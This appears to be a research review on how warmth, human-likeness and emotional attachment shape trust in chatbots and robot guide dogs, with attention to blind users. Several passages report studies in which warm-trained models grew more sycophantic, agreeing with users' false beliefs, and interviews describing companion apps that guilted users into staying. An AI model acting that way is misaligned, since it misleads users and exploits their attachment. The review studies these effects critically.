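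Besides using a friendly tone, a machine can seem human by having a face or a human-sounding voice, or by talking as though it had feelings. Researchers have long suspected that such features make people more forgiving of errors. De Visser and colleagues studied this in 2016, and *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises research showing that human-like agents keep users' trust better when they err. This is good when a reliable machine makes a single mistake, because people should keep relying on it. But when errors show that a machine has become less reliable, people should rely on it less, and a human-like manner may delay that.

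In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people talk to chatbots that varied in warmth, competence and empathy, over more than 2,000 interactions. Warmer chatbots seemed more human and more trustworthy, and people felt closer to them, especially when the subject was personal, such as relationship advice. More competent chatbots also seemed more trustworthy, but not more human. The study measured only how people felt about the chatbots, so it doesn't show whether anybody accepted more wrong answers.

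Several experiments found that human-likeness makes little or no difference. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers five studies of it. In one, giving explanations in a human-like form had no effect on trust. In another, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance didn't affect trusting behaviour. In a third, presenting the system as more human affected whether people took its advice, but only after the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. A fourth found that warmth built more trust than competence in human-like chatbots, while competence built more trust in machine-like ones. On that evidence, a cheerful manner might build less trust in a plain label reader than in an app with a name and a personality.

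People may also rely on a machine because they think it is intelligent, whether or not they think it has feelings. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) studied these beliefs separately. *The Embodied Hijack*, which cites this kind of experiment, reports that beliefs about a model's feelings predicted trust in its advice differently from beliefs about its intelligence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, a robot's advice swayed how people identified threats, more so if they thought the robot was relatively intelligent. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

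People can also follow a bad guide that has done nothing to win their affection, and making machines less friendly would not solve that problem. *What Are We Measuring?* (Khan, 2026) describes a 2016 experiment in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a staged emergency, including the half who had just watched it perform badly.

### Training a model to be warm

In the experiments by Manor and Yazan and their colleagues, the researchers chose which answers would be wrong, so warmth could affect only the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth changes the answers themselves. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then further trained five language models on the rewritten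 conversations and compared each with its original version.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" when replying to the myth that it can stop a heart attack.

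The gap between warm and original models was also wider, at 11 points, when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, could undermine one of the checks that blind users make, which is to question an answer. Be My AI corrected the price of a dog bed when a user questioned it, but a more agreeable model might change a correct answer just as readily. Ibrahim and colleagues tested typed questions, not photographs, so we don't know how large this effect would be in an AI describer.

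To check whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the extra training, whatever its tone. A model trained on long, rambling conversations may get worse at short factual questions. To test this, they trained three small models on 15,870 such conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. The table shows the average change in the share of correct answers across the three models, calculated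 from their published results.

| Test | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| Medical questions | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

On these tests, warmth added almost nothing to the damage from extra training. This seems to contradict the result with cold replies, but differences between the studies could explain it. Shi and colleagues used models with about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and about ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of much larger models, which extra training may damage less. Rewriting replies in a direct style might also improve accuracy enough to hide some of the damage. Unaltered replies are therefore a better comparison, but nobody in this dispute has yet reported using them with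 the larger models.

Other results from Shi and colleagues suggest that warmth itself does reduce accuracy. When they instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any extra training, its score on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. The score didn't fall when they instructed it to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. The effects also varied between models and tasks. The warm instruction halved one small Llama model's score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%.

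They then trained the models on examples closer to the test questions. Training on warm replies hardly changed the models' scores for common falsehoods, trivia and medical questions, but all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. When the replies had a tone suited to each subject instead, two models' scores on that test fell by less, and the third's improved. So warmth can make some models less accurate or honest, but it is unclear how much of Ibrahim and colleagues' 7.4 points it accounts for.

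Developers may be able to avoid part of this problem. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made four models warmer in tone and safer, though their accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell slightly.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored sycophancy and empathy separately in simulated conversations with eight recent models. In each conversation, a simulated user sent five messages and often pressed the model to agree. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Telling them to put accuracy first sharply reduced sycophancy but made them colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but its rate of failing to acknowledge users' feelings properly rose from 5% to 42%.

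A third prompt combined instructions to be firm and proportionately warm. It reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 25%, and almost none of Gemini's replies failed on empathy. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere, but the result suggests that a model can acknowledge a user's frustration without agreeing with a faulty reading of a label.

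### When both effects occur together

Warmth that affects both the user and the model could do more harm than either experiment alone suggests. Suppose a plain describer gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a warm one gets 174 wrong, an increase of 7.4 percentage points. Suppose also that users act on half of the wrong answers when the tone doesn't influence them, and on two-thirds when it does.

| Wrong answers acted on, out of 1,000 answers | Tone doesn't influence the user | Tone influences the user |
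|---|---|---|
| **Plain model's answers** | 50 | 67 |
| **Warm model's answers** | 87 | 116 |

These numbers combine results from different models and tasks, so they only illustrate how the effects multiply. The right fix depends on which effect is at work. If the model's answers have got worse, a plainer tone won't improve them, and the developer has to change the training or instructions. If users trust answers too much because a friendly tone makes them sound accurate, retraining the model for accuracy will reduce the number of errors they see but not their tendency to accept them.

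A warm tone might do the most harm during live guidance, because the user has little time to check. In one study, ChatGPT's live video mode encouraged blind participants to keep going while giving them wrong directions. But no participant heard the same directions in a neutral voice, so we can't tell whether the encouragement kept anyone walking longer. A fair test would give blind participants identical descriptions in a warm or a neutral voice, include some errors they could discover by touch, and record whether they checked and what they did next.

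### Why bonding and trust need separate measures

Researchers who study long relationships with machines often measure closeness with a trust questionnaire. Khan argues that this confuses trust in a robot's performance, which can change after one bad failure, with a bond. A bond builds slowly through contact and involves comfort in the robot's presence and distress at losing it.

Trust and attachment often occur separately. People can trust a robot vacuum cleaner without being attached to it. In one study that Khan cites, 18 of 19 families still had a reading robot four years after it arrived, though the children had outgrown it. The families described it as a member of the household. A trust questionnaire would not have detected this attachment, because the robot no longer had a job to do reliably. Guide dog handlers can also stay fond of a dog they no longer trust to guide them.

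Khan describes four states, depending on whether the bond and the trust are strong or weak. "Symbiosis", in which both are strong, is the ideal, partly because a bond makes the relationship more likely to survive a robot's failures. For a guide, that is desirable only if failures really are rare. A user who dismisses every error because of a long, happy history with the guide may not notice when it becomes unsafe.

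Khan considers "dependence", in which a person has a strong bond with a robot but little trust in it, the most dangerous state. The example is an older person who keeps taking a failing robot's reminders at face value. But such a person either still trusts the robot or relies on it despite their doubts. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by measuring only the bond and trust, so they also need to record reliance and compare it with how often the robot is right.

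Khan suggests measuring bonds through signs such as lower stress when the robot is near and how close people stand to it. Khan knows of no long-term study that combines such measures with an established trust questionnaire. These signs may also have causes other than a bond. A blind person may stand close to a robot because they are holding its handle, and may be calm because it has guided them well.

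Manor and colleagues separated trust in the robot's ability from a more emotional trust. Attentiveness raised the average score for emotional trust from 2.4 to 3.5 out of 7, while competence had no clear effect on it. But a few friendly gestures in one session are unlikely to create an attachment that anyone would grieve to lose. The experiment is evidence about attentiveness, but not about whether someone who has lived with a machine for years would follow it into more mistakes.

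## Emotional attachment to chatbots, dependence and loss

People can trust a friendly machine within minutes, but attachment usually takes longer. Most of the evidence on attachment comes from experiments in which people talked to a chatbot for weeks, and from what people wrote when a company changed or withdrew a chatbot they were fond of.

Many people get company from the same general chatbots that describe pictures for blind users. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of them, most had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used an AI designed for companionship.

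### Dependence and wrong answers

Emotional dependence on a chatbot goes further than fondness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures it by how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they feel they need it. In severe cases it resembles addiction.

Someone can be emotionally dependent on an AI without over-relying on it (acting on its mistakes), and the reverse is also possible. In an invented example, Carla talks to a companion app every evening and would be miserable without it, but she looks up anything factual elsewhere. Dev has no feelings about the app that reads his post and would readily swap it for a better one, but he pays whatever amount it reads out, even though it often misreads bills.

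### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

Dependence was low on average, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Among people who chatted for the same length of time, those who typed ended the month slightly more dependent than those who used the neutral voice (by about 0.07) or the expressive voice (by 0.11). People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose freely (by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but less dependent (by 0.06).

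Random assignment makes these comparisons stronger than a survey would, but people talked to the expressive voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed for 4.4, and Fang and colleagues adjusted for this difference. If a voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, the adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether giving somebody a voice instead of text makes them more or less dependent overall.

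People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable with other people. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a break-up in the second week, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the cause could have been something else, such as the holidays or the time of year.

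Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to be more dependent on it. They measured trust with a questionnaire and didn't record whether anyone acted on a mistake, so the study doesn't show whether dependent people follow more wrong answers.

In the parallel study *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million real conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content, and only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

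The two studies together show that usage data alone could wrongly suggest that voices make people emotional. When the researchers assigned people to type or speak, text conversations were more emotional. But in a separate sample of about 400,000 real conversations, most of the emotional cues that Phang and colleagues looked for were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. People may choose voice when they want to talk about their feelings and text when they want help with a document.

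### Chatbots that seek a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, varied how strongly a chatbot showed relationship-seeking behaviour. This included joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. By adding or subtracting different amounts, they made five versions of Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to intensely friendly.

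Each of the 2,028 adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people who used the relationship-seeking versions with those who used the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Finding the AI engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
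| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The friendlier versions therefore made people more attached without seeming more useful. The small increase in reliance is harder to interpret, because Kirk and colleagues used a single measure for wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using its information. Carla might score highly on the first and Dev on the last. Kirk and colleagues also didn't assess whether the advice was right, so the result can't show over-reliance.

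A moderately friendly version of the chatbot produced the most attachment, while the most intensely friendly one put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to the moderate version.

The friendly versions also lost much of their appeal, with people rating them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only four points more by the twentieth. People still became sadder at the end of conversations, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to it only once. This was probably more than politeness, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random.

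Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because, over the month, they wanted the AI more while liking it less. Some people will fit that description by chance, since it only requires one trend to rise and another to fall, so the difference between versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects instead of politics, it was about one more in every 11.

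After four weeks, the friendly versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). People felt a little better straight after talking to them, but this benefit shrank over the month. The trial makes a large average benefit or harm over four weeks unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects on people who are very isolated or who use a companion for years.

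### Is a chatbot good company?

One argument for chatbot companionship is access. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that a chatbot is available at any hour for little or no money, and that users needn't worry about annoying it. Many blind people worry about being a burden when they ask for help, so some might value this too.

Chatbots can also comfort people, at least for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief. In another study in the review, college students who had a wellness companion for six weeks had better well-being than students without it. Some users also practise with chatbots for conversations with people,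 according to research summarised in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026).

The student study doesn't necessarily conflict with Kirk and colleagues' result. It compared having a companion with not having one, whereas Kirk and colleagues compared a friendly chatbot with an unfriendly one. A chatbot might help people by letting them express their thoughts, whether or not it is friendly. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), so it isn't clear that talking about feelings is what helps.

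*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion every day. However, the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

Some companion apps also behave in ways that would be worrying in a friend. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed the user or made their love depend on how much the user put in. One participant's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved him. When another participant's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her. These users' accounts don't show how common such behaviour is, but they do show how an app can make a person feel guilty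 about leaving.

AI companions might also reduce the time users spend with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less human interaction and, in turn, lower well-being. Chatbots may be displacing friends, but people who are losing touch with their friends may also turn to chatbots. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that the risk seems greatest for heavy, emotionally dependent users who already lack human support. The case for access to AI companions is also strongest for these users.

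An average effect near zero could therefore hide benefits for some users and harm to others. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in. Interviews can't establish that the AI caused the change, but a trial could test the idea by comparing lonely and well-supported people, with and without an AI companion.

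### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Companies can change a chatbot overnight. In February 2023, the maker of Replika, a companionship app, abruptly removed its erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and many users found the new one cold.

Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study of both events by a team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% of the Replika posts and 15%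 of the ChatGPT posts also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These figures describe posts, and people who are upset are more likely to post, so the share of negative posts can rise much more than the share of unhappy users. De Freitas also cautions that Reddit users aren't typical and that words like "depressed" aren't a diagnosis. He doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, because it can give people a sense of security, but he worries that it leaves them exposed to a company's decisions.

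Users reacted so strongly to losing GPT-4o that OpenAI changed its plans for a time. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company brought the model back for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that developers' access would end that February. Users campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one campaigner, who called the model "Hugh" and wrote in a farewell to it, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye."

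An analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign, summarised in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), found that people mourned the model's personality rather than its abilities. An earlier study found a similar reaction among users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Most described the shutdown as a death, and people tried to recreate their companions on other platforms.

Some complaints were not about grief. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a user who said the new version struggled with reasoning and contradicted itself. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Roughly 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. A further 7% were about the practical details of the change, such as the notice period and the replacement model.

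Attachment could affect reliance indirectly. The GPT-5 update reportedly made ChatGPT less sycophantic as well as less warm, so people who wanted GPT-4o back for its warmth may also have been asking for a model more likely to agree with their mistakes. None of these analyses recorded how often people who kept or lost GPT-4o acted on wrong answers.

The language of death is also weak evidence of attachment, because people use it about machines they have only just encountered. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm appeared to watch with interest. Each student then switched the arm off. For half of them, all its motors cut out at once and it collapsed, while for the others it first folded slowly inwards.

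Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the arm collapse described this in negative terms, such as "dying" or "lifeless", compared with three of the 20 who saw it fold. Most of the second group said something like "going to sleep". Two minutes is too short a time to become attached to a robotic arm, so the students were probably responding to how the movement looked. Oberlender and Erel also cite research on people who had owned robots for longer. These owners called repairs "treatment" or "hospitalization", and some companies offer funerals for robots that they can't repair.

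A guide dog's handler usually expects its retirement, can often prepare for it, and may know that the dog is going to a good home. Many handlers want a new dog straight away, although they may still grieve deeply. When a chatbot is replaced, its user may also get a successor at once, but without having chosen it, and sometimes without a chance to say goodbye.

### Developers' rules on dependence

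OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, described it as avoiding patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed the section at the root level, so neither developers nor users can override it.

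OpenAI also began routinely testing new models for emotional reliance, which, according to Search Engine Journal, the company defines as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. That figure covers mental health crises as well as emotional reliance, and it counts replies, so it doesn't show that users became less dependent.

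In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This value would count against a companion chatbot that begs users to stay, and also against an AI describer that discourages a blind user from checking its answer by touch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

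Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals with dependence more directly. Anthropic asks Claude not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest, but accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. If someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while caring that the person has other support as well.

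OpenAI acknowledged in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its models did not yet fully follow the document. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest one reason any developer might find it difficult to make models follow such rules. Developers often train models on people's ratings of short conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking chatbot is most appealing. Tests of single replies could also miss dependence that develops over weeks.

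### Blind users

No study appears to have measured blind people's emotional attachment to the AI they use for access. The nearest research is about whether voice assistants are useful, and it doesn't cover whether anyone would miss a particular one. Oumard, Kreimeier and Götzelmann (2022), in *Pardon?*, surveyed 145 blind and visually impaired people, most of whom used assistants such as Siri or Alexa and found them helpful for things like audio entertainment, weather reports and alarms. *An ethnographic study of visual impairments for voice user interface design* (2019) describes people learning to use such devices at a charity, which they valued partly for the emotional support they got from others with similar eye conditions.

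Researchers can't fill this gap with results from sighted users. Many blind people use AI descriptions every day, but asking an app to read 30 labels is different from using a companion the way Carla does. The correlation between heavy use and loneliness may not hold for these blind users.

The usual questionnaires could also give misleading results. Fang and colleagues' measure of dependence includes distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. A blind person who lives alone may need an app to read the post, and losing it would be distressing even if they had no feelings for it. They could score as emotionally dependent because they have no other way to read their letters. Similarly, a handler without a dog may miss its guidance, its company or both.

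Researchers could distinguish attachment from a need for access by asking blind users how they would feel if an equally accurate describer with a different voice and manner replaced theirs. Someone who needed only the access would lose little, so missing the old describer would suggest attachment. Some of the regret would be practical, though, because the user would have to learn what mistakes the new describer tends to make. Researchers would also need to record how often each person acts on errors, since a user can miss the old describer and still check everything the new one reads out.

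## Robot guide dogs

A robot guide dog leads a blind traveller by a handle or leash, so the traveller can feel it turn, slow down or stop. It also runs software, so it may talk and recognise traffic lights, and its maker can change how it behaves. A user may be able to check it by feel, as with a dog, and by asking it questions, as with an AI describer, but it can also make the kinds of mistakes that both make.

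### What handlers want from a robot

Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 guide dog handlers and five trainers for *Towards Robotic Companions* to find out what a robot should copy from a real dog. The handlers had worked with dogs for a median of 21 years and knew the dogs' limits well. Only seven of the 17 who discussed finding an empty seat were confident that their dog could do it. Only two of 17 were confident that their dog would avoid overhead obstacles, and most had hit things such as branches, scaffolding or the side mirrors of trucks. In a bank, one dog didn't go around the rope barriers because it could walk under them.

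A dog also can't explain why it has stopped. Handlers who check with a hand or foot and find nothing may go on, and some have tripped off a kerb or fallen into a pool. A trainer recalled a former client who heard a train in a subway station with several platforms, thought it was hers, and told her dog to board. There was no train in front of them, and she fell and died. She might have survived if her guide could have told her there was no train and she had believed it.

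Handlers and dogs adapt to each other over the years. One handler walked to her office door without giving any directions and said, "I'm just hanging on." Two others had dogs that turned towards a familiar grocery shop when the handler was going somewhere else. Handlers overrule the dog when this happens but often don't try to train it out of the habit, because on other days they do want to go to the shop. They also teach their dogs rules that suit their own preferences. One dog learnt to stop at every crack in the pavement, while another handler wanted stops only for obstacles at least two inches high.

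That second handler, who grew up in New York, sometimes urges her dog along narrow parts of subway platforms that it treats as unsafe. Her school taught her never to do this. She may know the station better than the dog does, but she risks making it less willing to refuse.

Handlers liked the idea of a robot, though they assumed it would guide as well as a dog. It would suit people who have allergies or whose landlords ban pets. One handler wanted built-in satellite navigation instead of using several apps, and another wanted an alarm button. A 78-year-old woman liked the idea of leaning on it.

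The handlers' doubts about robot guides concerned trust, companionship and control. One said you would never trust a robot as you trust a dog, and another said it would lack "that special bond". Several wanted to be able to overrule the robot at any moment. But the handlers' accounts of their dogs suggest that trust comes largely from experience. One handler didn't yet trust her seventh dog with her life after nine days together. A robot could also earn trust through experience, and its user might then end up "just hanging on" too.

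Handlers also readily took responsibility for accidents. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the handlers' clear idea of what a dog can do, and warn that people may not understand a robot's abilities as clearly. Users who don't know what a robot can do can't tell which of its decisions to check.

### A robot that remembers the way

Some of the same researchers then built a four-legged robot that takes over navigation, using a single camera (Hwang, Giudice and colleagues, 2025, *GuideNav*). An operator first drives the robot along a route by remote control while the software saves a series of pictures. When the robot later guides someone, it compares its camera view with the saved pictures to work out how far along the route it is. It then estimates the direction and distance to the place where it took the next picture, walks there, and repeats this until it reaches the end of the route.

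GuideNav stores the route but has no dedicated system for planning a way around something new. This nearly reverses the division of work in a guide dog team, where the handler knows the route and the dog steers around obstacles.

Three experienced handlers tried the robot on routes they already knew. The researchers also took it to a course that trainers use to evaluate guide dogs, where one blindfolded trainer walked with it and another assessed it.

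| Person guided | Distance | Turns completed | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First handler | 780 m | 7 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Second handler | 1,410 m | 12 of 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Third handler | 2,020 m | 16 of 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Blindfolded trainer | 730 m | 11 of 11 | 1 | 1 |

The robot made every turn, but the researchers had to intervene about once every 800 metres, sometimes because of an unexpected obstacle. At that rate, someone who walked two kilometres a day would need help two or three times a day. The robot averaged about 0.66 metres per second, less than half the 1.4 that the researchers say a guide robot should reach.

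The trainer who assessed the robot called its movements very safe, but the blindfolded trainer found them abrupt. She could feel through the harness when a dog slowed down, but the robot gave fewer such cues. She scored its usability at 52.5 out of 100, compared with 80 for a guide dog. Two of the handlers gave it over 90. The third, who had some sight, gave it 32.5 after her first walk and 40 after her second.

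One of the enthusiastic handlers was surprised that nobody had been steering the robot. "Really it was a hundred percent itself?" she asked. If she had thought that a researcher was in control, some of her ease on the walk may have come from trust in the researcher.

### Joint work or delegation?

A video study by Due compared walking with a guide dog and walking with a robot dog that a person steered remotely. According to Zandi and colleagues, the study found that the traveller and the guide navigate together, rather than the traveller simply delegating the task.

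Due analysed one blind woman's walks along a short outdoor route, first with her own dog and then with a robot guide dog. A low wooden pallet lay on the pavement. The dog tried to lead her around it over the grass. She pulled the dog back, found the pallet with her cane, and then accepted the detour. The robot climbed onto the pallet, ended up at an angle and pulled her off sideways, and she cried out. It couldn't detect through the harness that she was in difficulty.

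At the bike, the dog slowed and stepped in front of her, and she searched the space ahead with her cane. The robot pulled her sharply onto the grass and back, and she followed without objecting or probing with her cane.

The walk with the dog fits the idea of joint work well, but the walk with the robot looks more like delegation. Delegating may have been sensible, because she had walked the route before and the operator, who could see it through the robot's cameras, had described the pallet to her as they approached it. One person's walks can't show how people usually behave with a robot, but they suggest that the way a robot moves could affect whether its user checks the path. The dog's hesitation prompted her to use her cane, while the robot's brisk pull gave her no reason to.

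### Safe for the robot, dangerous for the person

A robot can also plan a path that is clear for itself but not for the person holding its handle. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot's sensors are typically only 30 to 50 centimetres above the ground. The robot may walk under a bent branch that hits its user in the face.

The user also wears a phone with a depth sensor on the chest. The robot normally steers by its own camera, but if the phone detects something close in front of the person, its command takes priority and makes the robot brake or turn. Six blindfolded sighted people tried this in a hallway with three obstacles on the floor and two, a lamp and a branch, hanging at head height.

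| | No robot | Robot alone | Robot and phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per person | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Average time | 42 seconds | 36 seconds | 52 seconds |

Across all six people, the phone reduced collisions from 12 to 8. The result is promising, but the test was very small, and blindfolded beginners don't have a blind traveller's skills. Participants felt safest with the phone, although they still hit something more than once on average. Some bent down to follow the robot, so the phone pointed at the floor and couldn't detect hanging obstacles.

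The system also describes nearby obstacles aloud, but it bases the descriptions on pictures from the robot's low camera, so it might stop for a lamp without describing it. The user would then not know why the robot had stopped, like a handler whose dog has stopped.

Another design allows for where the person is walking. In *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog*, Golemo, Moniz and colleagues (2026) put sensors in the joint of the robot's handle to measure the handler's position. The software marks the person as a circle on its map and tries to keep both the circle and the robot clear of obstacles. On a tight turn, a controller that planned only for the robot led the person into a rubbish bin in all three runs. Milo kept the person clear in all three, but the robot touched a planter in two, which is preferable to the person hitting something. The researchers don't report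 any tests with blind users.

### Robots on the street

China has about 17.3 million people with visual impairments and only about 400 working guide dogs, and companies there have begun to sell guide robots. One Beijing company says more than 200 of its robots are in use, mainly in large cities, according to *AI助盲眼镜、智能导盲犬加速落地，科技助盲仍面临哪些挑战？* (冀, 2026), a Chinese article on guide robots and AI glasses. In September, another company, Chuqian in Chengdu, expected to deliver 2,000 robots by the end of the year. That would be about five times the number of working guide dogs, but the robot was still in testing.

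Some people will borrow a robot instead of owning one. In early December, Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that people in Suzhou could book one of several dozen robots, called Xiaosu, through an app. Chuqian wants public bodies to buy robots for shared use in places like hospitals and parks. A person who gets a different robot each time can't develop the partnership that handlers describe, unless the user's settings carry over. But robots with the same software probably share many faults, so what a user learns about one may apply to the others until the next update.

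Robots may also reach people who have never travelled alone. *“赛博导盲犬”上岗，视障人士出行更顺畅* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026) describes a woman in China surnamed Wang who has been blind for 60 years and never dared to go out by herself. She came to trust Chuqian's robot after helping to test it several times, and hopes to visit friends with it one day. She could gain more from a robot than an experienced handler would, but someone with little practice in orientation is less likely to notice when the robot takes a wrong turn.

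The makers' accuracy figures aren't enough to determine how far to trust these machines. Shen and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first wheeled-legged guide robot, with 99% indoor obstacle avoidance rate*, report that the robot's maker puts its outdoor obstacle avoidance rate at 96% or more. A robot that fails to avoid 4% of obstacles will fail twice, on average, during a walk with 50 of them. It also matters whether the company counted a success whenever the robot got past an obstacle or only when the person did too.

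Guo Jiale, a guide dog handler, tried a robot at an exhibition in Beijing and found it inflexible. At a narrow gap, her dog judges whether they can get through and uses its body to tell her to turn sideways. She said the robot just followed its program. She estimated that about 60% of her need for a dog is for walking and 40% is emotional. This is one person's estimate, but if it is right, even a robot that guided perfectly would leave much of her need unmet.

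Manufacturers have noticed the demand for companionship. Xiaosu's developer lists "emotional companionship" among the robot's functions, and the robot that Shen and Zhang describe also offers it. This might comfort some users, but the experiment with an attentive robot dog suggests that friendly behaviour can make an incompetent guide seem more trustworthy.

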